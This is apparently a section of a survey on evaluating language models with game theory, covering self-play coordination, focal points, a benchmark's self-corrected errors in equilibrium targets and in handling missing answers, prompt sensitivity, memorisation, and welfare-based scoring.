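*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tests whether copies can use such reasoning in one-round games without communicating. Its 13 models include two that companies host, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 smaller open-weight models. Each copy sees the payoff table, learns that its counterpart runs the same model, and must maximise its own reward. It returns a probability for each action, and the researchers calculate the expected joint payoff, a, from the two replies. The score is

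(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N

(a − N)/(N − W) if a is below N

Here N is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, O is the highest joint payoff in the table, and W is the lowest. The two-player part has seven scored types of game, with two to ten actions per player.

Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 scored 0.86 to 1.00 in coordination, stag hunt, chicken and anti-coordination (where the players gain by choosing different actions), and 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three. The open models' scores varied widely. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and in a public goods game, but several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, fell below −0.5 in anti-coordination. Neither model size nor the number of actions explained much of the variation.

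The researchers also tested the open models in games between teams, with four to six agents in total. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best when each agent had two actions. With three actions, almost every model scored below 0 in almost every type of game.

#### Whether the copies beat Nash

In the opening example, both copies choose action A and receive 3 and 2, whereas the mixed equilibrium would give them 1.2 each. These payoffs fit a battle of the sexes, in which the players prefer different actions but earn nothing unless they match. Neither copy could gain by switching alone, so, as in the stag hunt discussed earlier, they are playing a Nash equilibrium and have done better than only the worst symmetric one.

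In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so a positive score means that the copies departed from it. This requires at least one copy to cooperate, which is a dominated action, but it doesn't require the copies to reason about each other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies that each independently cooperate half the time have an expected joint payoff of 4.5 and score (4.5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or about 0.63. Most open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the benchmark's prisoner's dilemmas. The benchmark's payoffs may differ from these, but scores in that range could come from random choices.

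Foster found that several models tend to choose the first-listed action, and this habit could explain some of the other results. If both copies see the actions in the same order, the habit makes them choose the same action, which helps in coordination games but makes them fail in anti-coordination games. The researchers rotated the labels between trials to control for this, but rotation does not help if both copies see the same rotated list.

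Suppose each player in an anti-coordination game earns 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise, and the score counts each success as +1 and each failure as −1. With two actions, copies that have identical information differ at most half the time, so their average score cannot exceed 0. With ten actions, copies that each choose one at random differ nine times in ten and average 0.8, though their average payoff is still no higher than in the mixed equilibrium. Averaged over games with two to ten actions, the highest possible score for copies with identical information is about 0.57.

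GPT-5.6's score of at least 0.86 therefore suggests that its copies could tell their roles apart. The researchers queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, but they attribute the open models' failures to the lack of a player index that could break the tie. If the prompts did include player numbers, the failing models missed an easy solution, such as Player 1 taking the first action and Player 2 the second. If the prompts did not, those models lost points for failing at something that exact copies cannot do reliably.

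The study also lacks a comparison in which the same models expect a different partner, so its results could come from either reasoning about a copy or habits that the copies share.

### Focal points

A focal point is an option that players choose because it stands out, even though the payoffs do not favour it. Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960 to explain how people coordinate without communicating. Two copies of the same model might have an advantage in coordinating this way, because the same options are likely to stand out to both.

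In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured that advantage with 16 models and 301 people. They set twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some players only had to give a valid answer, some had to give the same answer as another player, and some had to give a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

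| Same answer (%) | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Copies of the same model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36 | 52 | 8 |

Much of the copies' success at matching came from similarities that were present even without an incentive to match. The incentive also changed their answers. When asked for a positive number, models answered "1" 5.8 percent of the time without an incentive and 78.8 percent of the time when they had to match. The same similarity hurt them when they had to give different answers. Copies of Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer 93 percent of the time. The models could have done much better, since copies agreed only 12 percent of the time when asked to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random.

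Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, rather than another language model, raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points in the matching task and lowered it by 2.0 points in the task that rewarded disagreement. Copies in these games therefore coordinate mainly because they are alike, and knowing this adds little.

Different options may stand out to models and to people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to choose the same prize as a partner from champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people overwhelmingly chose money, while models most often chose chocolate. Extra reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B sometimes wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

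Aharon and colleagues measured coordination with an index that is about 1 for random choices and equals the number of options when everyone agrees. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group. People alone scored 1.85 in the Amsterdam matching task and 2.18 in Nottingham. When the researchers pooled GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's, the index was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. An agent that coordinates well with its copies may therefore be a poor partner for a person.

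### Reporting self-play

A report on self-play should state whether the agents were told that they faced a copy, whether their prompts gave them different roles, and whether the options appeared in the same order for both. It should also give the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies agreed more at lower temperatures, whatever the incentive. A self-play score is easier to interpret alongside the score for random choices and the model's score in the same game when the prompt does not mention a copy.

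Evaluators also need results against other models, because self-play can reverse a ranking. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that always cooperates earns 3 against its copy, and one that always defects earns 1. If each is equally likely to meet either kind of opponent, the cooperator averages 1.5 and the defector 3. A cooperator could plausibly meet a defector, since cooperation rates varied widely among Affonso's models. Self-play can also make models look worse than they are. When the task was to give different answers, copies of the same model gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent across all pairs of models. The pricing experiments also had different results when the sellers ran different models.

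The most informative format is a table of every model against every other, with the self-play results on the diagonal. Evaluators should also report what each model knew about its partner, because models may overestimate how similar they are. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, models almost always defected when similarity was measured by how often they gave the same answers to very hard exam questions. Their average payoff was 1.02, on a scale where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. The average rose to 1.62 when the models judged their similarity themselves, from each other's answers and reasoning on those questions.

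## When the benchmark itself is wrong

A model's strange score may come from an error in the solution, the prompt or the software that runs the game, though evaluators usually look for the explanation in the model. The score alone rarely shows which is at fault. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) documented such errors in unusual detail in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*. They published a benchmark, audited it themselves and released a correction that withdrew several of their main findings.

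### The benchmark and its first results

The benchmark was meant to measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. Seven models played 1,855 games in 28 pairings, including seven that matched a model with a copy of itself. Each pair played five kinds of game: a bluffing game called Strategic Claim, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, a game in which both players try to say the same word, a clue-giving game, and a first-price auction used as a control. The models received Elo ratings, which are used in chess to compare players' strength based on wins and losses.

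The audit invalidated two findings from the first release. One was that the models' bluffing came within 4 percent of equilibrium by the last rounds. The other was that only one model, Kimi K2, played the prisoner's dilemma with measurable rationality.

### A bluffing target from the wrong payoffs

In Strategic Claim, each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims either that number or, as a bluff, a higher one. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. According to the first release, players holding 1, 2 or 3 should bluff 34.0 percent of the time in equilibrium.

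That derivation gave a challenger 3 points for catching a bluff and took away 2 for a false accusation. In the game that the models actually played, catching a bluff earned 4. If a share b of claims are bluffs, a challenge earns on average

4b − 2(1 − b) = 6b − 2

This is zero when b is 1/3, so a challenger is indifferent when one claim in three is a bluff. Opponents would always challenge if bluffs were more common than that, and would stop challenging if they were rarer, which would make bluffing safe. With a reward of 3, the indifference point would be 2/5.

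The one-third figure is a share of all claims, whereas the benchmark recorded how often players bluffed when they held a low number. Low numbers make up half of all draws, and players with high numbers don't bluff in equilibrium, so players with low numbers have to bluff two-thirds of the time. For example, players holding 1 or 2 could always bluff, spreading their claims evenly over 3, 4, 5 and 6, while everyone else tells the truth. Each of those four claims would then be false one-third of the time.

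The exact solution in the correction has the same two rates, 2/3 among low numbers and 1/3 overall. The old target of 0.340 happened to be close to the correct overall rate, but the benchmark compared it with the rate for low numbers alone. A model that bluffed on a third of its low numbers therefore looked almost perfect while bluffing half as often as it should.

With the right target, the apparent progress towards equilibrium becomes a retreat. The recorded bluffing rate fell from 0.52 in the first two rounds to 0.35 in the last two. This closed 93 percent of the gap to 0.340, but it doubled the gap to 2/3, from about 0.15 to 0.31. (Missing answers also distorted these rates, as explained below.)

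The first release contained a clear sign that its solution was wrong. According to its appendix, a player holding 1 could gain about 6.4 points by claiming 4, which the supposed equilibrium opponent never challenged. Payoffs in the game ran only from −4 to 8, so a strategy that leaves this much to gain from switching is not close to an equilibrium. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the solution as an approximation and kept it as the target.

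### A last round that nobody announced

The first release scored the prisoner's dilemma by backward induction, although nobody had told the players how long the game would last. It stated that they knew the game lasted at most 15 rounds, which would make defecting throughout the only solution, and it presented the models' 70 percent cooperation rate as a departure from rational play. Because the players did not know the limit, backward induction did not apply and the benchmark had no single correct cooperation rate.

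### Missing answers that became moves

Some models reason at length before they answer, and this hidden reasoning counts towards their output limit. When a model reached the limit before answering, the benchmark's software silently filled in a fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma this move was to defect, and in Strategic Claim it counted as honest. In the auction it was the equilibrium bid of half the bidder's valuation, so a model that had not answered looked like an optimal bidder.

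| Game | Model | Empty or unusable answers | How the first release interpreted the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Kimi K2 | 78% | Well-timed defection |
| Strategic Claim | Kimi K2 | 99.5% | Near-equilibrium play |
| Strategic Claim | GPT-5-mini | 86% | Near-equilibrium play |
| Word matching | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.3% | A task too easy to separate models |
| Word matching | Kimi K2 | 83.5% | A task too easy to separate models |

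Kimi K2's step-by-step reasoning used up the space for its answers, which made its cooperation appear to fall from 77 to 5 percent over the prisoner's dilemma. The first release mistakenly presented that reasoning as a possible explanation for the model's distinctive play. The models that did answer cooperated 85 to 99.5 percent of the time.

A default move can also hide the opposite behaviour. GPT-5-mini's recorded bluffing rate on low numbers was 12.7 percent, but only 14 percent of its recorded answers were real. If the missing answers were spread evenly and all counted as honest, the model bluffed about nine times in ten when it answered. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now draw no conclusions about either model's bluffing.

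The default moves also distorted other models' ratings, because an Elo rating depends on results against particular opponents. Kimi K2's automatic defections took points from cooperative partners and earned it the highest rating in the prisoner's dilemma, 1886; the next best was 1566. In Strategic Claim, every model that answered properly had six rivals, including two that mostly gave no answer. Removing one model at a time from the final table, as the first release did to check a correlation between ratings, doesn't fix this, because the other models' ratings still include their games against the removed model.

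The word-matching ratings had a separate fault because both players received the same score in every game, so every game was a draw and every rating stayed at exactly 1500. The first release presented this as a sign that the task was too easy. The task was easy, since players matched 99.6 percent of the time in the 264 games where the software could read every answer, but the ratings would have been the same however hard it was. The list of matched words also contained an artefact, the word "word", which was the second most common match and appeared in 62 games.

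### Why the rationality parameter lost its role

The first release ranked models by λ, the quantal response parameter for how strongly choices follow payoffs. GPT-4o-mini scored highest in Strategic Claim, at 0.61, but all seven models fell below the human range of 1.0 to 2.5. Pechon-Elkins and Chun suggested that the models were playing so close to equilibrium that their options had nearly equal payoffs, which makes λ hard to estimate, but this explanation relied on an incorrect equilibrium.

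The correction compared several rules for predicting whether a model would bluff on a low number. It fitted the rules that had adjustable parameters to 70 percent of the games, then tested every rule on the rest. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each rule gave to the model's actual choice. A coin flip would score 50 percent.

| Model | Bluffing rate | One fitted rate | Constant rate of 2/3 | Quantal response |
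|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 55% | 41% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 70% | 36% | 50% |

Quantal response predicted the models' choices hardly better than a coin flip. Each model's average bluffing rate alone predicted them at least as well. For nearly all the models, the best-fitting λ, which measures how strongly a player favors higher-payoff actions, was zero. That normally means random choice, yet GPT-4o-mini bluffed only 11 percent of the time, so its choices were far from random. Because λ cannot be negative, the best fit is zero both for a player that chooses at random and for one that consistently chooses the lower-payoff action.

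Three models bluffed at close to the equilibrium rate overall, but not with the right numbers. In the exact equilibrium, a player always bluffs with two of the three low numbers and never with the other. The models' individual choices agreed with this pattern only 29 to 56 percent of the time. Claude Haiku bluffed 50 percent of the time with a 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3, although a player with a lower number has less to lose by bluffing.

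More games would not have solved the problem. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun simulated players that followed the quantal response formula, their method recovered most values of λ well from the same number of games as in their data. They therefore now treat λ as a summary of the data, not as a measure of strategic sophistication.

They also withdrew an earlier table that had sorted the models into near-equilibrium, partly rational and random players. The table had scored different models on different sets of possible actions, which readers could have spotted from the published figures. Under its scoring formula, a random player choosing among A actions n times should score 2n ln A. Solving for A with the published figures gives about 2.9 actions for GPT-4o-mini and 5.9 for Kimi K2, although both played the same game.

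### When wording changes the result

The first release included a test of prompt wording. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku each played ten games of Strategic Claim against a copy of themselves under each of three prompts. The original prompt described claims and challenges, a formal one described reports and verification thresholds, and a minimal one gave only the payoffs. In the first release, both models stopped bluffing entirely under the formal and minimal prompts.

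The corrected results are very different. GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 0.08 with the original prompt to between about 0.65 and 0.67 with the reworded prompts, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 0.59. Rewording the prompt therefore moved GPT-4o-mini from far below the equilibrium rate to almost exactly that rate, although the game's solution had not changed.

The test does not show which part of the wording mattered. The formal prompt changed the vocabulary and described the mechanism, while the minimal prompt removed the story. Pechon-Elkins and Chun caution that these tests used only self-play, and that different models might interact differently. Both copies received the new wording, so a model might have bluffed more because it understood the payoffs better, or because its opponent, another copy of itself, challenged less.

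Formatting alone can have large effects. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and presented this instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed past rounds had little effect.

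Most changes of form have smaller effects. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open-weight models in five kinds of game. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by giving an agent a selfish persona, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. But swapping the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Evaluators can't predict which harmless-looking changes will affect which models, so they need to check a score from one prompt against scores from several others.

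### Whether a correct answer is recalled or worked out

Famous games and their solutions appear throughout the text that language models learn from. A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may have compared the payoffs, or it may have recognised the game and repeated the textbook answer.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two abilities in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. The model did well on named games, so the paper then tested it on unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs. The model had four attempts at each game and succeeded if any attempt came close enough to equilibrium.

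| Success rate | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Equal probability on every action | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Linear-programming solver | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single well-chosen action was good enough in 72 percent of the 2×2 games, so difficulty with mixed strategies doesn't explain most of the model's failures there. The required answer format may have caused some of them. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave readable answers only 8 percent of the time, and Nie and colleagues did not treat its low score as a measure of reasoning.

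More advanced models also know more about famous games than obscure ones. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 5, on factual questions about two official Pokémon games and two less documented fan-made variants. All four did substantially better on the official games. The questions tested knowledge of facts rather than strategy, but the gap shows how much a game's fame can affect the results.

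A model that has memorised the solution to the one-round prisoner's dilemma can answer any version of it, because defection is always dominant. Liu and colleagues, whose CHBench study fitted models of limited reasoning to language models, argue that nothing leaks from training because a classic game is a class of games, not a particular instance. This is reasonable for games whose solution depends on the exact payoffs, but not for the one-round prisoner's dilemma.

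*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It points out that they face new opponents, play in different styles despite presumably similar training texts, and explain how they adapt. The new opponents are the best evidence of the three, although a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat would also work against them. The different styles could come from differences in later training, and a written explanation need not describe what produced the move.

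### Remedies for memorisation

Generated games, such as GenStrat's, are the most direct remedy. Shadarevian and colleagues note that models can still apply general strategic knowledge to their generated betting games, which is what the games are meant to measure. The remaining problem is that models can train on similar games. *GIFT* (2026) trains models on classic matrix games with randomly transformed payoffs. When Nie and colleagues trained their model on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games, its success rate on new 5×5 games rose from 2 to 61 percent, but it still failed on nearly all ordinary 12×12 games. A high score on generated games may therefore show little beyond skill at one family of games.

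Changing the payoffs of a famous game can make the answer a model remembers wrong. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. If rock's win over scissors is worth 2 points instead of 1, the equilibrium becomes rock 1/4, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. A model that still plays each action equally often loses an average of 1/3 of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock.

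Bin Tareaf applied the same idea to the ultimatum game, with 100 points to divide. In his version, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so a responder who wants the most points should reject anything below 40. People are usually said to reject offers below about a third, so offers of 33 and 37 help to show whether a responder is calculating or relying on a remembered threshold.

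Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason, put its threshold in the right place. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human pattern better than it fits the payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. It wasn't following the human pattern either, and seems not to have responded to the offers at all, so a wrong answer after the payoffs change is not always a sign of memorisation.

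Another of Bin Tareaf's changes made cooperation the dominant action in every round of a repeated dilemma. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. The payoffs gave it no reason to defect, but people often defect at the end of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Evaluators can also disguise a game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) left out the game's name and the prison story, and had models answer "blue" or "yellow". A model that knows the game can still recognise it from the ranking of the payoffs, and a new story can itself change behaviour. Asking a model whether it recognises the game isn't enough to tell whether the disguise worked. Bin Tareaf asked models this outside the game and found that recognition predicted none of the behaviour he measured.

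### Checks to run before scoring a model

An evaluator can find many of these faults by running simple programs on the benchmark in place of a language model. The programs should receive the same situations and answer in the same format, and their answers should go through the same parser (the software that turns text into moves) and scoring code.

1. Play the solver's strategy, with the payoffs taken from the code that runs the game. It should get full marks, and no alternative strategy should earn noticeably more against it. In Strategic Claim, a correct solver would have bluffed on two-thirds of its low numbers, and the target of 0.340 would have marked it down.
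2. Play at random, and then always choose the first-listed action. If either program scores well, the game or the scoring rule can't separate skill from chance or habit.
3. Return an empty answer every time. The program should get no score at all. In the auction, it would have looked optimal.
4. Shuffle the options separately for each player, and check whether the result changes.

Testing a random player can show that a game is easier than it looks. In 20×20 games with normally distributed payoffs, a player that chose every action with equal probability met Nie and colleagues' standard for success in every game, because large random games tend to have equilibria close to uniform. Their trained model met the standard in only 37 percent of games. Without the random player for comparison, an evaluator might have taken 37 percent as a respectable score on a very hard problem.

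Bin Tareaf reinterpreted his results after shuffling the options in one of his games, in which 24 agents had to settle on a shared name from a list of ten. With several models, the agents seemed to agree immediately, always on the first name. But all the agents saw the list in the same order, and the software replaced unreadable answers with the first entry. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent a differently ordered list and replaced unreadable answers with random names. Five models had previously met the benchmark's standard for agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point it could detect. After the changes, their agents still settled on a shared name, but they had to negotiate, which took 75 to 129 interactions.

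Failed answers should stay out of the score for strategic skill, but dropping them can inflate the score of a model that fails mostly on hard decisions. Suppose half of 100 decisions are easy. A model answers all the easy ones and gets 90 percent right, then answers only half of the hard ones and gets 60 percent of those right. It is right on 80 percent of the decisions it answered, but on only 60 percent of all decisions. Evaluators should report both figures and the failure rate, after checking that the length limit leaves room for an answer. The later Kimi K2.5 returned no empty answers in the bluffing game.

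In a two-player game, one missing move also changes what the opponent faces, so it is safer to discard the match and replay it. Shadarevian and colleagues removed failed matches and kept only complete pairs of deals. When their parser could not read an answer, it chose a random legal move. This happened on at most 0.33 percent of any model's moves, which is too rare to have much effect on a ranking. In GPT-5-mini's bluffing games, by contrast, the software supplied 86 percent of the answers.

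## Equilibrium play and desirable conduct

A benchmark with the right solution, clear prompts and working software can still reward bad conduct. A Nash equilibrium is stable when each player pursues its own payoff, but its outcome may not be good for the players or anyone else. An evaluator who wants to judge conduct therefore needs a reference point besides the equilibrium.

### Welfare, Pareto improvements and the price of anarchy

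Welfare combines all the players' payoffs into one number. Utilitarian welfare, the most common version, is their sum. Rawlsian welfare, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the payoff of the worst-off player. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off.

A three-player public goods game from *CoopEval* shows how these ideas differ. Each player has 1 point and either keeps it or contributes it. Contributions grow by half and the players share the total equally, so each contributed point returns 0.5 to every player. A player who contributes gives up 1 point and gets back only 0.5 of it, so keeping the point is the dominant strategy.

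| Contributors | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equilibrium) | – | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 |

Going from no contributors to three is a Pareto improvement, because everyone gains 0.5. Going from none to one is not a Pareto improvement, because it lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5, even though it raises the total. With two contributors, no Pareto improvement is possible, since any change would reduce the free rider's 2 points, although a third contribution would raise the total.

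The price of anarchy is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Here it is 4.5/3 = 1.5. In the stag hunt described earlier it is 8/4 = 2, even though the best outcome there is also an equilibrium.

The price of anarchy changes if every player receives a fixed bonus. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) gave each agent 20 tokens per round and multiplied contributions by 1.6. Each agent ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes fully and 20 if no one contributes, so the price of anarchy is 1.6. But each agent also received 20 tokens to reward or punish others. Counting these raises the payoffs to 52 and 40 and lowers the ratio to 1.3. Cooperation is worth 12 tokens per agent either way, so evaluators should report the difference between the payoffs as well as their ratio.

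### Two agents, three rankings

Suppose one agent always keeps its point in the three-player game and another always contributes. Each agent acts for a user, called its principal. An evaluator tests each agent in a group with one person who contributes and one who does not.

| | Agent that keeps | Agent that contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the equilibrium contribution | 0 | 1 |
| Principal's payoff | 1.5 | 1 |
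| Total payoff of the group | 3.5 | 4 |
| Principal's payoff if all three players use this agent | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent that keeps its point plays closer to equilibrium and earns its principal more, while the other agent produces higher welfare. If everyone uses the same agent, the ranking by principal's payoff also reverses, as it did under self-play in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports this reversal in two older OpenAI models. Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But all-o1 groups averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups.

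High contributions do not guarantee high welfare either. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents using o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting contributed an average of 12.57 tokens. With those contributions and no punishment, each would have earned about 47.5 tokens per round. They earned 36.95, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, so punishing free riders destroyed more than the contributions created.

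### Using welfare as the answer key

GT-HarmBench scores models mainly by whether they reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. Cobben and colleagues started with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of them as involving strategic interaction and matched each to one or more of six standard games with two players and two actions. It then wrote a scenario with payoffs for each match and graded the scenarios. The 1,535 that passed include the 490 prisoner's dilemmas mentioned earlier and 379 games of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both suffer badly if neither does.

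Across 15 models, pairs of copies reached the best total in 61 percent of scenarios. The average conceals large differences between games.

| Best total payoff reached (%) | All games | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 87 | 98 | 92 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 84 | 87 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63 | 59 | 91 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63 | 18 | 91 | 85 |
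| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35 | 2 | 54 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score but fail in different games, so a developer would need different remedies for them. Gemini mostly defects when defecting has the higher payoff, yet it usually takes the risk of cooperating in a stag hunt. GPT-5.2 plays safe more often in stag hunts, and in about 42 percent of them both of its copies ended up in the safe, lower-payoff equilibrium.

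The scores also depend on each model playing against a copy of itself. When Cobben and colleagues combined the recorded choices of different models, Claude 4.5 Opus's score fell from 88 to 67 percent even though its own choices were the same, mostly because it cooperated with models that defected.

They also added sentences to the prompts to try to improve outcomes. The most effective addition, which described a mediator who privately recommended an action, raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in most games the mediator recommended the action that the benchmark scores as correct, so this mainly tests whether models follow advice. Other additions made outcomes worse in the game of chicken. When the prompt told each player that the other had signed a contract to swerve, mutual crashes rose from 6 to 38 percent. Going straight is the best response to an opponent who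 will swerve, but both players had received the same assurance.

### Changing the rules so that self-interest suffices

Designers can change the game instead of asking agents to act against their own payoffs. *CoopEval* compares ways of doing this in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and the public goods game above. It prompted six models to maximise their own points.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. A mediator could offer to cooperate for both players if both delegate their choice to it, but to defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating. A contract could instead require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. Defecting against a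 cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table puts payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

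| Rules | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record shown | 0.32 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition made outcomes slightly worse without a mechanism and much better with one. In their written reasoning, the agents usually justified cooperation by their own payoff, so the results do not depend on the models being generous. In theory, all of the mechanisms can support full cooperation among self-interested players, but none guarantees it, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under each.

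A group can also score high while dividing the points unequally. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, although Claude's figure is imprecise. Scores can exceed 1 because contracts move points between players. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too nice in this setting, and its principal might reasonably call that a failure.

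These experiments also qualify the claim that models cooperate less as their reasoning improves. In one-round public goods games, Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in only 20. The gap was much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated in 99 trials without extended thinking and 93 with it. *CoopEval* cites such findings as its motivation, but in its own one-round games the newer models defected whether or not they reasoned first.

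### When a role outweighs the payoffs

Agents may not be pursuing the payoffs in the table. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. Everyone choosing the green action was an equilibrium in 41 scenarios, and in the other 12 the equilibrium was for everyone to choose the environmentally harmful action. The researchers tested four small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and varied whether the prompt described each role's motives and whether it showed the payoffs.

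When the prompts described the roles' motives, the models almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when the prompts also included the full payoff table. Removing the descriptions and showing the payoffs raised the rate to 65 percent for Qwen-7B and 90 percent for Qwen-32B. The Llama and Mistral models stayed at zero.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad use Nash equilibrium only to diagnose whether play follows the payoffs, not as a standard of good behaviour. This is sensible, because an activist who gives up points to campaign for the environment may be doing exactly what the prompt described. Equilibrium rates alone also don't show that an agent is calculating. The same prompt change that raised Qwen-32B's equilibrium rate to 90 percent in the harmful scenarios cut it from 96 to 17 percent in the green ones. If the model had started responding correctly to the payoffs, it should have done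 well in both. It may instead have become more inclined to choose the harmful actions regardless of the payoffs.

The harmful scenarios had only 60 runs per condition, and larger models may behave differently. Still, someone using such agents to forecast how industry would react to a carbon tax could get a green outcome because of the role descriptions.

### Populations of agents

Most of these games involve only a few players. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups as large as 256 by having models write their strategies as computer programs. For each of three games, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 programs when told to be selfish and another 512 when told to serve the group. Once written, a program could be run at no further cost, and a developer could inspect it before deployment.

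The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. The table shows the eventual welfare in each 20-round game, where 0 is the worst possible total and 100 the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 91 | 15 |

In a single round of this public goods game, contributions double, so the price of anarchy is 2 for any group size. But a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four and only about 3 percent in a group of 64. The price of anarchy measures how much the players could lose, but not how hard it is to avoid the loss. Small groups also have a better chance of consisting entirely of cooperative agents, which then earn enough for other users to copy them.

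More cooperation can lower a group's total payoff. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who does not contribute keeps 1 extra point. A group of four earns 10 points in total with two contributors but only 8 with four. Exactly two contributors is also an equilibrium, because either would lose a point by withdrawing. An agent that always contributes can therefore depart from equilibrium and also reduce the group's total. The programs written to serve the group did contribute too much in this game.

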